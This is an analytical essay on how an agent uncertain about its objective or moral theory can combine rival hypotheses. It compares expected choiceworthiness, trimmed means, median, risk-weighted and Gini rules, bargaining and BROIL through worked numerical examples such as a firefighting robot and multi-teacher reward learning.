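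The robot enters the right-hand room, although it has 99% credence that the left-hand one is better. The right-hand room scores 9,000 points higher under deontology and the left-hand room scores one point higher under utilitarianism, so the robot chooses the right-hand room as long as its credence in deontology is above 1/9,001, or about 0.011%.

Small corrections to the credences therefore do not solve the problem. *Accounting for Context*, a later paper with the same robot, reduces the credence of a theory when circumstances make its evaluation of an action unreliable. In one example, it uses a factor of 0.1. If the robot reduced deontology's credence that much for both rooms, deontology would still have about nine times the credence it needs.

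### Which rules allow fanaticism

Szabo and colleagues define fanaticism in terms of dominant groups of theories. A group is dominant if the agent would rank the options the same way using only that group as using all the theories, but differently using only the remaining theories. A rule is k-fanatical if, for any initial theories and options, one can add a dominant group whose total credence is at most k. It is Pascalian if this holds for every k between 0 and 0.5.

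The definition covers all starting points because a low-credence theory can reasonably decide the outcome. For example, if two theories with equal credence exactly cancel out, a third with 1% credence may break the tie.

They prove four theorems:

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Expected choiceworthiness | Pascalian |
| Maximin | Pascalian |
| Mean after trimming a credence of up to k from each end | Not fanatical for total credences up to k, but fanatical for any limit above k |
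| Median | Not fanatical for any total credence below 0.5 |

For expected choiceworthiness, the proof adds a theory with credence c that gives the options scores of m/c, 2m/c, 3m/c and so on, with the highest score going to an option other than the current favorite. The agent multiplies these scores by c, so they add m, 2m, 3m and so on to the options' totals. If m is larger than any gap between the existing totals, the new theory determines the whole ranking.

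Maximin is even easier for a new theory to control. The theory only has to score every option below all the existing scores, whatever its credence. But it can't control maximin with very high scores. Suppose an optimistic version of deontology scores the left room 1,000 and the right room 2,000. The lowest scores are then the utilitarian −1 for the left room and −2 for the right, so the robot goes left.

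A rule is not fanatical if there is at least one starting point at which no low-credence group can take over. Szabo and colleagues use an agent that begins with a single theory. If the added theories have a total credence of at most k, each one scores above or below the original theory, and trimming removes them. They don't change the median either, because the original theory still has more than half the credence.

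This guarantee is weaker than it sounds when no theory has a majority. Suppose two theories each have a credence of 0.49 and a third has 0.02.

| Option | Credence 0.49 | Credence 0.49 | Credence 0.02 | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5.43 |
| Y | 8 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 4.06 |

Both of the larger theories favor X, but the median rule selects Y because the third theory's scores fall in the middle. The third theory therefore determines the choice with only 2% of the credence, even though the stakes are not extreme.

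### What happens to the trimmed credence

Szabo and colleagues set the credence of every trimmed theory to zero but do not rescale the remaining credences to add up to 1. In the firefighting example with k = 0.1, their formula gives −0.99 for the left room and −1.98 for the right. They report −1 and −2, the values that rescaling would produce. The robot goes left in either case, because it trims deontology when evaluating both rooms.

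In other cases, rescaling changes the choice. Suppose the credences are 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45, and k is again 0.1.

| Option | Scores | Trimmed | Without rescaling | With rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0, 10, 10 | The 0 | 9 | 10 |
| Y | 9.5, 9, 10 | Nothing | 9.5 | 9.5 |

Y's lowest and highest scores each come from a theory with a credence of 0.45, which is too large to trim. The agent picks Y without rescaling, because X loses a tenth of its total weight, but picks X with rescaling.

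Without rescaling, a trimmed theory in effect contributes a score of 0, so the choice depends on where the scale's zero is set, even when the theories share a scale. If we subtract 20 from every score in the table, X is worth −9 and Y −10.5, and the agent switches to X. With rescaling, the agent chooses X both before and after the subtraction. The four theorems hold with or without rescaling, but a designer who adopts the rule should rescale.

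Trimming whole theories also brings back the problem of duplicates. With k = 0.1, a theory with a credence of 0.15 keeps all its influence. If the designer lists it as two copies with a credence of 0.075 each, the agent can trim one of them.

A risk function r avoids both problems if r(p) stays at 0 until p reaches k, then rises in a straight line to 1 at p = 1 − k. This removes a fixed share of credence from each end, the weights add up to 1, and splitting a theory doesn't change the result.

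### Discarding the worst score or stressing it

Trimming and generalized Gini weights both depend on rank, but they treat the worst score in opposite ways. The table applies several rules to the robot's two rooms, with rescaling for the trimmed mean.

| Rule | Weight on deontology | Left | Right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean, k = 0.1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | Left |
| Median | 0 | −1 | −2 | Left |
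| Expected choiceworthiness | 0.01 | −100.99 | −11.98 | Right |
| REU, r(p) = p² | 0.0199 | −199.98 | −21.86 | Right |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 0.2 | −2,000.8 | −201.6 | Right |
| Maximin | 1 | −10,000 | −1,000 | Right |

Making the agent more cautious increases the fanatical theory's influence. The p² rule almost doubles it, and CVaR multiplies it by 20.

The same numbers could come from an ensemble of 100 reward models, one of which has detected a dangerous flaw that the others missed. A designer would then want the agent to take the low score seriously. Because the scores and credences are identical in the two cases, no rule that uses only this information can heed the warning in one case and dismiss the fanatic in the other. The designer also needs some information about where extreme scores come from.

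One compromise is to trim only the highest scores, as CVaR at a level of 90% does. This is somewhat appealing for reward models because it discounts a high score that only one model gives. But it doesn't protect against a hypothesis that predicts extreme losses.

Whether a theory's extreme scores act as a threat or a promise can depend on its zero point. If we add 20,000 to both of the robot's deontological scores, they become 10,000 and 19,000. The right room is still better by 9,000 points, so expected choiceworthiness still favors it. Under the p² rule, however, deontology now gives both rooms their best score, so its weight falls from 0.0199 to 0.0001. The left room is then worth 0.0001 and the right −0.0998, so the robot goes left. An agent that uses rank weights without a principled zero point may therefore follow or ignore a fanatical theory only because of an arbitrary choice of zero.

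### Baker's dilemma for risk-weighted expected utility

Baker considers whether a risk-averse agent could use REU to avoid being swayed by improbable theories with extreme stakes. In the example, the agent has a credence of 0.99999 in a moderate theory and 0.00001 in a fanatical one. The first option scores 10 under the moderate theory and 5 under the fanatical one, while the second scores 5 and 1,000,000. Their expected scores are about 10 and 15, so averaging favors the second option.

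With r(p) = p², the fanatical theory's weight on the second option falls to one in 10 billion. The options are then worth about 10 and 5, so the agent makes the moderate choice. But the agent switches back to the second option if the fanatical score rises above about 50 billion. REU has raised this threshold from about 500,000 but hasn't removed it. If the score is infinite, any positive weight gives the option infinite value.

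A risk function could instead reduce small enough probabilities to zero, but Baker argues that this faces other objections. The agent might treat a near-certain gain of a penny with a tiny chance of doom as just a penny. The agent would also have to ignore some improvements or become vulnerable to money pumps, and versions that avoid fanaticism may produce cyclic preferences. Baker concludes that REU has serious difficulty with fanaticism whether the uncertainty is moral or factual.

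A bounded utility function limits how much any score can count. Baker illustrates this with U(x) = 100 × tanh(x/100), which stays between −100 and 100. It reduces the score of 1,000,000 to 100, so the moderate option wins by 9.97 to about 5. It also sends the firefighting robot left, by −1.99 to −2.98. Baker notes that the function protects against threats through risk seeking rather than risk aversion, because it flattens large losses. Rank weights for a cautious agent have the opposite effect.

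Bounding can hide large differences in stakes when all the stakes are high. Suppose one option scores 100,000 under a theory with a credence of 0.49 and 0 otherwise, while another scores 10,000 under a theory with a credence of 0.51 and 0 otherwise. The function turns both high scores into 100, so the agent picks the second option by 51 to 49, despite the tenfold difference in stakes. Baker adds that an agent may be unsure whether to bound its utility. Far more is at stake under the view that it should not, so the original problem can recur when the agent weighs the two views.

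A designer cannot easily solve the problem by excluding high-stakes theories. For any moral theory, we can describe another that gives the same verdicts with stakes a million times higher. Baker argues that the usual grounds for choosing between theories hardly distinguish the two, so we cannot know that every such version is false. The same difficulty arises with inferred reward functions, because multiplying every reward by a million leaves the best policy unchanged.

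### The price of ignoring a minority

The median avoids these calculations by ignoring stakes almost completely. Szabo and colleagues acknowledge that if one theory has more than half the credence, the median disregards all the others, however much is at stake under them. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.51 that an action is slightly beneficial, with a score of 1, and 0.49 that it is catastrophic, with a score of −1,000,000. The median is 1, so the agent prefers the action to doing nothing, which is certain to score 0.

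Szabo and colleagues suggest moderate trimming as a compromise between sensitivity to credences and to stakes. With k = 0.1, the agent would reject the action in this example, because a credence of 0.49 is too large to trim. But the cutoff is abrupt. In the firefighting case, the robot goes left if its credence in deontology is 0.1 and right if it is 0.101. Trimming with a risk function makes the change in weight gradual but barely changes the outcome. At a credence of 0.101, deontology's weight is only 0.00125, which is still more than 11 times the weight needed to send the robot right.

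## Whether the reasons for rank weights among people apply to hypotheses

Efficiency, impartiality and the transfer principle are the axioms that support falling rank weights among people. An agent can apply the same weights to value hypotheses, as BROIL does, but it needs a reason to, because only one of the hypotheses describes what is at stake.

Dietrich and Jabarian (2021), in *Decision Under Normative Uncertainty*, point out that uncertainty about values and the veil of ignorance look alike formally. Someone who is unsure which values are correct has a list of possible valuations and a probability for each, as does someone behind the veil who doesn't know whose values they will have. They note that we can therefore reinterpret Harsanyi's disagreement with Rawls as one about moral uncertainty. But an argument about people applies to hypotheses only if its premises are also true of hypotheses.

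### The axioms one by one

Efficiency applies to hypotheses as well as to people. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, give the example of Abdullah, who runs a grant program and divides his credence between a utilitarian theory that counts all sentient animals and one that counts only humans. A proposal to give cash to poor communities scores 10 under both theories. A proposal to study migraines by injecting rats with randomly selected chemicals scores −50 under the first theory and 0 under the second, so the cash grant is better whichever theory is correct.

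The case for efficiency among people is that someone gains and nobody loses. It is at least as strong among hypotheses, because the result may turn out better and cannot turn out worse. But averaging also satisfies efficiency if every hypothesis has some credence, so the axiom does not support rank weights in particular. It excludes only rules that ignore some of the scores, such as maximin and the median.

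Impartiality between people does not carry over unchanged to hypotheses. Swapping two people's welfare levels makes no difference because people matter equally, but hypotheses may not be equally likely. Dietrich and Jabarian observe that Harsanyi's impartial observer has the same chance of being each person, whereas someone with moral uncertainty may have more credence in one valuation than in another. If the credences in two hypotheses are 0.9 and 0.1, an option that scores 10 under the first and 0 under the second is better than one with those scores swapped.

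The best reply is to be impartial between equal shares of credence. An agent with credences of 0.6 in H1, 0.3 in H2 and 0.1 in H3 can divide them into ten shares of 0.1, with six for H1, three for H2 and one for H3. If exchanging the scores of any two shares makes no difference, the rule treats hypotheses in proportion to their credence. Risk-weighted expected utility (REU) meets this condition because it depends only on how probable each score is. The reply works, but the agent now treats two shares alike because it has no more reason to expect one than the other, not because they have equal moral standing. An agent that trusts some of its credences more than others, as people do with Ellsberg's two urns, could reject even this version.

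The transfer principle is the hardest to justify for hypotheses. A transfer here lowers an option's score under a hypothesis where it is high and raises it under one where it is low, without changing the credence-weighted average. If H1 has twice the credence of H2, for example, a loss of 2 points under H2 balances a gain of 1 point under H1. Among people, such a transfer is an improvement because the worse-off person has a stronger claim, or because inequality is bad in itself. Neither reason applies to hypotheses, because a hypothesis has no welfare that a low score could harm, and there is no inequality between a result that happens and one that doesn't. Rawls's complaint that averaging treats a society as if it were one person also has no counterpart, because nobody suffers under one hypothesis so that somebody else can gain under another.

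One reply is that hypotheses are parties with claims of their own, like the delegates in Newberry and Ord's moral parliament. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt similarly describe moral theories as bargaining over what the agent will do. But they call this talk of bargaining "only metaphorical", and add that there is no obvious fact about what would happen if the theories failed to agree. We can take a formula from the bargaining metaphor, but the metaphor cannot give hypotheses a claim to fair treatment.

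A better reply is that a hypothesis, if correct, can involve real people. If H3 is correct, option A really does score 0, which may mean that the agent has treated people badly. Buchak's shoulder case supports being cautious by default when acting for others, as an agent unsure of its objective usually is. This is a serious argument, but it supports caution about results rather than fairness between hypotheses.

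### A coin toss between two hypotheses

A test can separate caution from fairness. Suppose two equally likely hypotheses, H1 and H2, replace the two people in the earlier coin-toss example. One option scores 10 under H1 and 0 under H2, and another scores 0 and 10. With weights of 3/4 on the lower score and 1/4 on the higher, each option is again worth 2.5. A fair coin toss between them has an expected score of 5 under either hypothesis, so it is worth 5.

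When the columns were people, the same toss gave both of them a chance of the 10. When the columns are hypotheses, the toss has no benefit, because with or without it the agent has a one-half chance of getting 10 and otherwise gets 0. An agent that picks the first option gets 10 if H1 is correct, and one that tosses the coin gets 10 if the coin selects the option that suits the correct hypothesis. Yet an agent that ranks expected scores would give up almost 2.5 points under each hypothesis to use the coin.

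The agent can avoid this by ranking scores at a different stage. The table compares three versions of the rule, all with r(p) = p², which gives the same weights of 3/4 and 1/4. In the shared gamble, the coin decides between 10 and 0, and the result is the same under both hypotheses.

| Option | Rank expected scores | Rank scores after each toss, then average | Rank all possible results together |
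|---|---|---|---|
| 10 under H1, 0 under H2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Coin toss between the two options | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Shared gamble | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 4 for certain | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Ranking the scores after each toss removes the preference for tossing the coin, but it still gives different values to the coin toss and the shared gamble, which both offer an even chance of 10 or 0. Only the version that applies REU to every combination of hypothesis and coin result gives the same value to options with the same chances. It also never gives the agent a reason to randomize. When an agent mixes two options, its probability of scoring at least a given amount is the average of the two options' probabilities. Because r is convex, r of that average is at most the average of the two values of r, so the mixture is worth no more than the average of the two options' values.

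This version can choose an option that is worse under every hypothesis. Suppose a gamble's value under each hypothesis is its expected score. The shared gamble is then worth 5 under both hypotheses, and the certain option is worth 4. The agent therefore knows that the gamble is better whichever hypothesis is correct, but it still chooses the certain 4. Ranking after each toss avoids this mistake with the shared gamble but not with the coin toss, which also has an expected score of 5 under both hypotheses. Ranking expected scores never makes this mistake, but it is the version that gives something up for a useless coin, whereas averaging has neither problem.

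A planner who rejects an option that everyone prefers can argue that inequality is bad in itself. That argument doesn't apply to rejecting an option that is better under every hypothesis, so the planner has to explain how the option can be the wrong choice when it is certainly better by the correct standard. One possible explanation is that the hypotheses determine how good each result is but not how much risk to take.

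Ranking all the results together also has practical drawbacks. It makes the agent cautious about chance variation in its returns as well as uncertainty about its objective. It also requires knowing how returns vary from run to run under each reward function, so BROIL's linear program, which uses only expected returns, no longer works.

### Whether to weigh moral theories at all

Caution might justify rank weights over hypotheses even if fairness does not. Any such argument depends on the premise that an agent should weigh rival theories by its credence in each and by how much is at stake under each, instead of following just one. Philosophers call this moral hedging. The term also covers ordinary averaging, so it does not imply aversion to risk.

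Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *Against Moral Hedging*, presents a counterexample to maximizing expected moral value and to a larger family of rules for moral uncertainty. The paper suggests that these rules fail because they assume that amounts of moral value can be meaningfully compared between theories, and Nissan-Rozen argues that they can't. This would be a bigger problem for rank weights than for averaging, because rank weights require comparing levels as well as units.

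Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, argues that rationality at least sometimes requires an agent to hedge. The argument starts from the view that what is rational for an agent depends on its beliefs about how valuable its options really are, which can be uncertain because of doubts about morality as well as facts. Tarsney also argues that the content of moral theories should determine how we compare them. This is most promising when the theories are similar. Dietrich and Jabarian give the example of egalitarian theories that differ only in how strongly they oppose inequality.

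In *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, Makins proposes replacing each theory's own scores with how much the agent would want each option if that theory were true. These desires take into account both the agent's moral commitments and its other interests. Makins argues that this avoids the problem of comparing theories, since the desires all belong to one agent. But the desires may already reflect a special concern to avoid terrible results, in which case adding rank weights would count that concern twice.

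### Caution about moral value

Makins also gives a reason to treat moral uncertainty like any other kind. We do not use one decision theory for the weather and another for elections or financial markets, so without further argument we should not make an exception for morality. On this view, an agent should take the same attitude to its value hypotheses as it takes to ordinary risks, whether it is cautious or averages over them, but the argument does not establish which attitude is right.

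Zhao's *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* quotes a passage in which Chelsea Rosenthal compares an act that might be either extremely good or morally horrific with one that is at most mildly good or mildly bad. The two acts may have the same expected moral value, but Rosenthal thinks that risking a moral catastrophe is sometimes reckless.

Zhao thinks that these considerations extend to uncertainty about facts, but argues that they should not change what we do there. Suppose 1,000 people have a deadly disease. One response has an even chance of saving all of them or none, and another is certain to save 400. Many people would choose the certain 400. Zhao's argument against this has three steps:

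1. Over a long series of independent choices, the expected total grows in proportion to the number of choices, while its spread grows only with the square root of that number. After 100 such epidemics, the risky policy has less than a 3% chance of having saved fewer people.
2. Everyone who is not extraordinarily risk-averse would therefore prefer a policy of always choosing the higher expected value. Zhao thinks that this holds for people who follow REU as well.
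3. We should judge each choice as part of the series to which it belongs, so we should maximize expected moral value every time.

Zhao limits the conclusion to uncertainty about facts. The argument requires independent risks, and the risks from moral uncertainty are not independent, because a theory that is correct on one occasion is also correct on the next. For example, suppose an agent with r(p) = p² chooses 100 times between an even chance of 10 or 0 and a certain 4. If a new coin toss settles each result, the risky series is worth about 472 and the safe one 400. If every result depends on whether H1 is correct, repetition does not reduce the risk, because the risky series yields either 1,000 or 0, and it is worth only 250.

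This is the kind of further argument Makins asks for, since it gives an agent a reason to be neutral about luck but cautious about hypotheses. It shows only that one good argument against such caution does not apply, not that the caution is correct. The agent would also face the coin-toss test again. BROIL, which ranks expected returns, combines these two attitudes.

A series of choices can still reduce moral risk if different choices favor different hypotheses, but an agent that applies rank weights to one choice at a time may miss the opportunity. Suppose it faces two choices, each between a certain 3 and an alternative. The first alternative yields 8 under H1 and 0 under H2, and the second yields 0 under H1 and 8 under H2. With a weight of 3/4 on the worse outcome and 1/4 on the better, the agent values each alternative at 2, so it takes the certain 3 twice and ends up with 6. Taking both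 alternatives would have given it 8 under either hypothesis. An averaging agent values each alternative at 4 and takes both.

### What bargaining adds

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find a related problem in their bargaining approach. Each moral theory acts as a party to a bargain, and the agent chooses the option that maximizes

(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂ × … × (uₙ − dₙ)^pₙ,

where uᵢ is the option's expected score under theory i, dᵢ is the score that theory would get if bargaining failed, and pᵢ is the credence in it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a credence-weighted average of log(uᵢ − dᵢ). The logarithm is concave, so the rule is averse to moral risk. It does not use ranks, but like BROIL it applies its caution to expected scores.

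In their example, a donor called James is deciding how to divide a fixed budget between fighting poverty and improving animal welfare. Fighting poverty is enormously more valuable under one theory, and improving animal welfare is under another. If value is proportional to spending, averaging never favors a split over giving everything to the cause with the higher average value. Many people still feel drawn to splitting the money. The bargaining rule can justify this. It divides the budget in proportion to credence in each theory if failure to agree would give each theory its worst available score.

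But under the rule, James could just as well toss a weighted coin and give the whole budget to whichever cause wins, because the expected scores are the same. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split the money would be just as content with the coin. They consider the defense that if many donors tossed coins, they would split their money as a group. They reply that this mixes a coordination problem with the problem of moral uncertainty, and that it is better to solve the problem of moral uncertainty first.

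The objection is about where the rule applies caution, so it does not count against all moral risk aversion. Suppose the credences are equal, and giving the whole budget to one cause scores 10 under one theory and 0 under the other. If the agent ranks all results together with r(p) = p², an even split is worth 5 and the coin toss is worth 2.5. This matches the preference that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt attribute to people like James. However, the rule can still overrule a verdict that all the theories share.

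They also object that the bargaining rule's result depends on how the agent divides up its decisions. Jenny must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to efforts to prevent human extinction. The choice about the donation matters far more under one theory, and the choice about killing matters far more under the other. If Jenny applies the rule to each choice separately, she should toss a fair coin for each. If she applies it to both together, she should let two die and fund the prevention of extinction, which scores 9 out of a possible 10 under both theories. Rank weights lead to this second result even if Jenny considers the choices one at a time, provided the theories share a scale. But rank weights fail in the earlier case of two chances to take a certain 3.

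Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that at least one version of expected choiceworthiness is better than bargaining. They think the most plausible reason to disagree is that bargaining resists fanaticism somewhat better. Defenders of cautious rank weights cannot use this reason, because these weights increased the influence of the low-credence theory in Szabo and colleagues' firefighting case.

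### Taking the attitude to risk from the hypotheses

The agent might not need to choose a level of caution for itself. In the 2018 version of *Decision under Normative Uncertainty*, Dietrich and Jabarian argue that the usual expected-value method takes its attitude to ordinary risk from the valuations the agent considers possible, but imposes risk neutrality about which of them is correct.

Suppose every hypothesis applies r(p) = p² to ordinary luck. An even chance of 10 or 0 is then worth 2.5 under each hypothesis, so the usual method also values it at 2.5. But the usual method assigns a value of 5 to an option that is certain to score 10 if H1 is correct and 0 if H2 is correct, even though the agent is certain that the correct valuation is risk-averse. Dietrich and Jabarian conditionally defend an "impartial" method, which applies the risk attitude found in the valuations to both kinds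 of risk and would therefore value the second option below 5 as well.

This partly resolves the earlier conflict. If the hypotheses are themselves cautious, they all rank the certain 4 above the shared gamble, so an agent that ranks all results together no longer overrules them. It can still overrule them in other cases, as Nebel's example of Cat and Dan shows if we replace the two people with hypotheses.

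The impartial method also implies that if every hypothesis is neutral to risk, the agent should be neutral to risk about which one is correct. Standard reinforcement learning evaluates policies by expected return, so this argument would not support rank weights for an agent whose hypotheses are ordinary reward functions. Its designer would have to believe that the true objective is itself averse to risk.

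In the 2021 version of the paper, Dietrich and Jabarian examine what maximizing expected value could mean, but do not defend doing so. They distinguish methods that take the expectation at different stages, and note that the same choice arises for maximin rules for moral uncertainty.

### When a column stands for people's values

Some tables do not clearly belong to either category. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trains agents on feedback from several teachers with different preferences. In one simulation, a running robot learns from one teacher who prefers speed and another who prefers slow, energy-saving movement. The teachers compare pairs of short clips, and the system fits a separate reward model to each teacher's answers. It then trains six policies, each to maximize a different weighted average of the learned rewards.

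The columns in this system can have three meanings. If the teachers are stakeholders, each has a claim to a robot that behaves as they want. Adikari and colleagues also describe teachers as experts on different objectives. Ordinary operators can judge whether a robot has picked up an object, while specialists judge how stable its grip is and how quickly its parts will wear out. The columns are then criteria, and the specialists have no personal claim to a high score for grip. Finally, each reward model is only an estimate of what a teacher wants. The researchers deliberately reversed up to 15% of the teachers' answers in some tests, so several reward models fitted to one teacher's answers would be rival hypotheses about that teacher.

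A designer can tell these cases apart by asking which columns would remain in the table if the agent learned everything relevant. The columns for the teacher who prefers speed and for grip stability would remain, but the column for a mistaken reward model would not. Fairness between columns makes sense only if the columns would remain and they represent someone with a claim.

Adikari and colleagues trained the running robot to maximize generalized Gini welfare, with weights of 2/3 and 1/3 on the teachers' learned rewards, and got results comparable to those from weighted averages. With the same weights, the best compromise in the original set of policies scored 4,886, while the best compromise from an earlier method, which fits one reward model to all the teachers' answers, scored 3,313. The experiments suggest that designers can apply fairness weights to learned rewards, but Adikari and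 colleagues explicitly leave open which trade-off is fair.

Their solution is to offer the whole set of policies and let each stakeholder choose one. The main results therefore report each teacher's return from the policy that suits that teacher best. This works if everyone can have their own robot, but if they must share one, somebody still has to choose a compromise. The agent is in a worse position with rival hypotheses, because it cannot choose the policy that is best under the correct hypothesis without already knowing which hypothesis is correct.

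A credence can also represent public support for a theory, as in *Accounting for Context*. The people who favor each theory all exist, so some of the reasons for fairness apply again. A coin toss gives each side a chance of getting its way, and a side that always loses can complain. Impartiality here applies to individuals, so each theory's weight depends on how many people favor it.

However, the complaint may not be about welfare, since people who believe that animals matter are not necessarily worse off when animals suffer. They can instead claim a say in the decision, but a low score under their theory does not measure how much say they had.

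Public support for a hypothesis is not evidence that it is correct. Suppose 90% of a group favors H1 and 10% favors H2, but the arguments for each are equally good. One option scores 10 under H1 and 0 under H2, and another scores the reverse. Weighting the scores by support gives the options averages of 9 and 1, while weighting them by credence gives both an average of 5. An agent that stores only one number for each hypothesis cannot represent both its public support and the agent's credence in it.

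### Fairness within hypotheses and caution across them

An agent that is uncertain about its objective and serves several people can use a two-level rule. It first combines people's welfare under each hypothesis and then combines the results across hypotheses, with different weights at each level. In the table below, the agent serves two people, and hypotheses H1 and H2 are equally likely. "Fair" and "cautious" both mean a weight of 3/4 on the lower number and 1/4 on the higher.

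| Option | Welfare under H1 | Welfare under H2 | Average at both levels | Fair to people, average over hypotheses | Average over people, cautious about hypotheses | Fair and cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | 10, 10 | 0, 0 | 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Certain inequality | 10, 0 | 10, 0 | 5 | 2.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Safe and equal | 4, 4 | 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

An agent that is fair to people but neutral about hypotheses chooses the shared fate, in which both people do well or both do badly. An agent that averages over people but is cautious about hypotheses chooses certain inequality, in which one person does well and the other badly under either hypothesis. An agent that is both fair and cautious chooses the safe option. A single set of rank weights over all four numbers would give the first two options the same score, since each contains two 10s and two 0s.

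Using both sets of weights makes the agent much more cautious than either set does alone. The worse-off person under the worse hypothesis gets a weight of 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16, compared with 1/4 under averaging. A designer who copies a moderate set of weights into both levels may therefore get a more extreme rule than intended.

The order of the two steps also matters, as it did for the coin toss among people. A fourth option gives the two people 10 and 0 under H1, and 0 and 10 under H2. It is worth 2.5 if the agent measures fairness within each hypothesis, and 5 if it first averages each person's welfare over the hypotheses. The lower value seems more appropriate if the aim is to avoid unequal results, because the agent's uncertainty about which person will have 0 does not help that person.

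Measuring fairness within each hypothesis takes more computation than averaging each teacher's reward models first. If the agent has three possible reward models for each of two teachers, and any combination could be correct, it must evaluate nine joint hypotheses. With five teachers, it must evaluate 243. But because Gini welfare is concave, averaging first can overstate expected welfare and never understates it.

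*Impartial Evaluation Under Ambiguity* considers an impartial observer who judges distributions of well-being when the state of the world is uncertain. It proves from weak conditions of rationality and benevolent sympathy that the observer must be neutral to uncertainty and that judgments about society must be strongly separable. If we treat hypotheses as states of the world, cautious weights over hypotheses violate neutrality and rank weights over people violate separability, so a designer who uses either has to reject at least one of the conditions. The designer might defend the weights over people by rejecting benevolent sympathy on the grounds that inequality is bad even when nobody prefers to avoid it, but cannot defend the weights over hypotheses this way.
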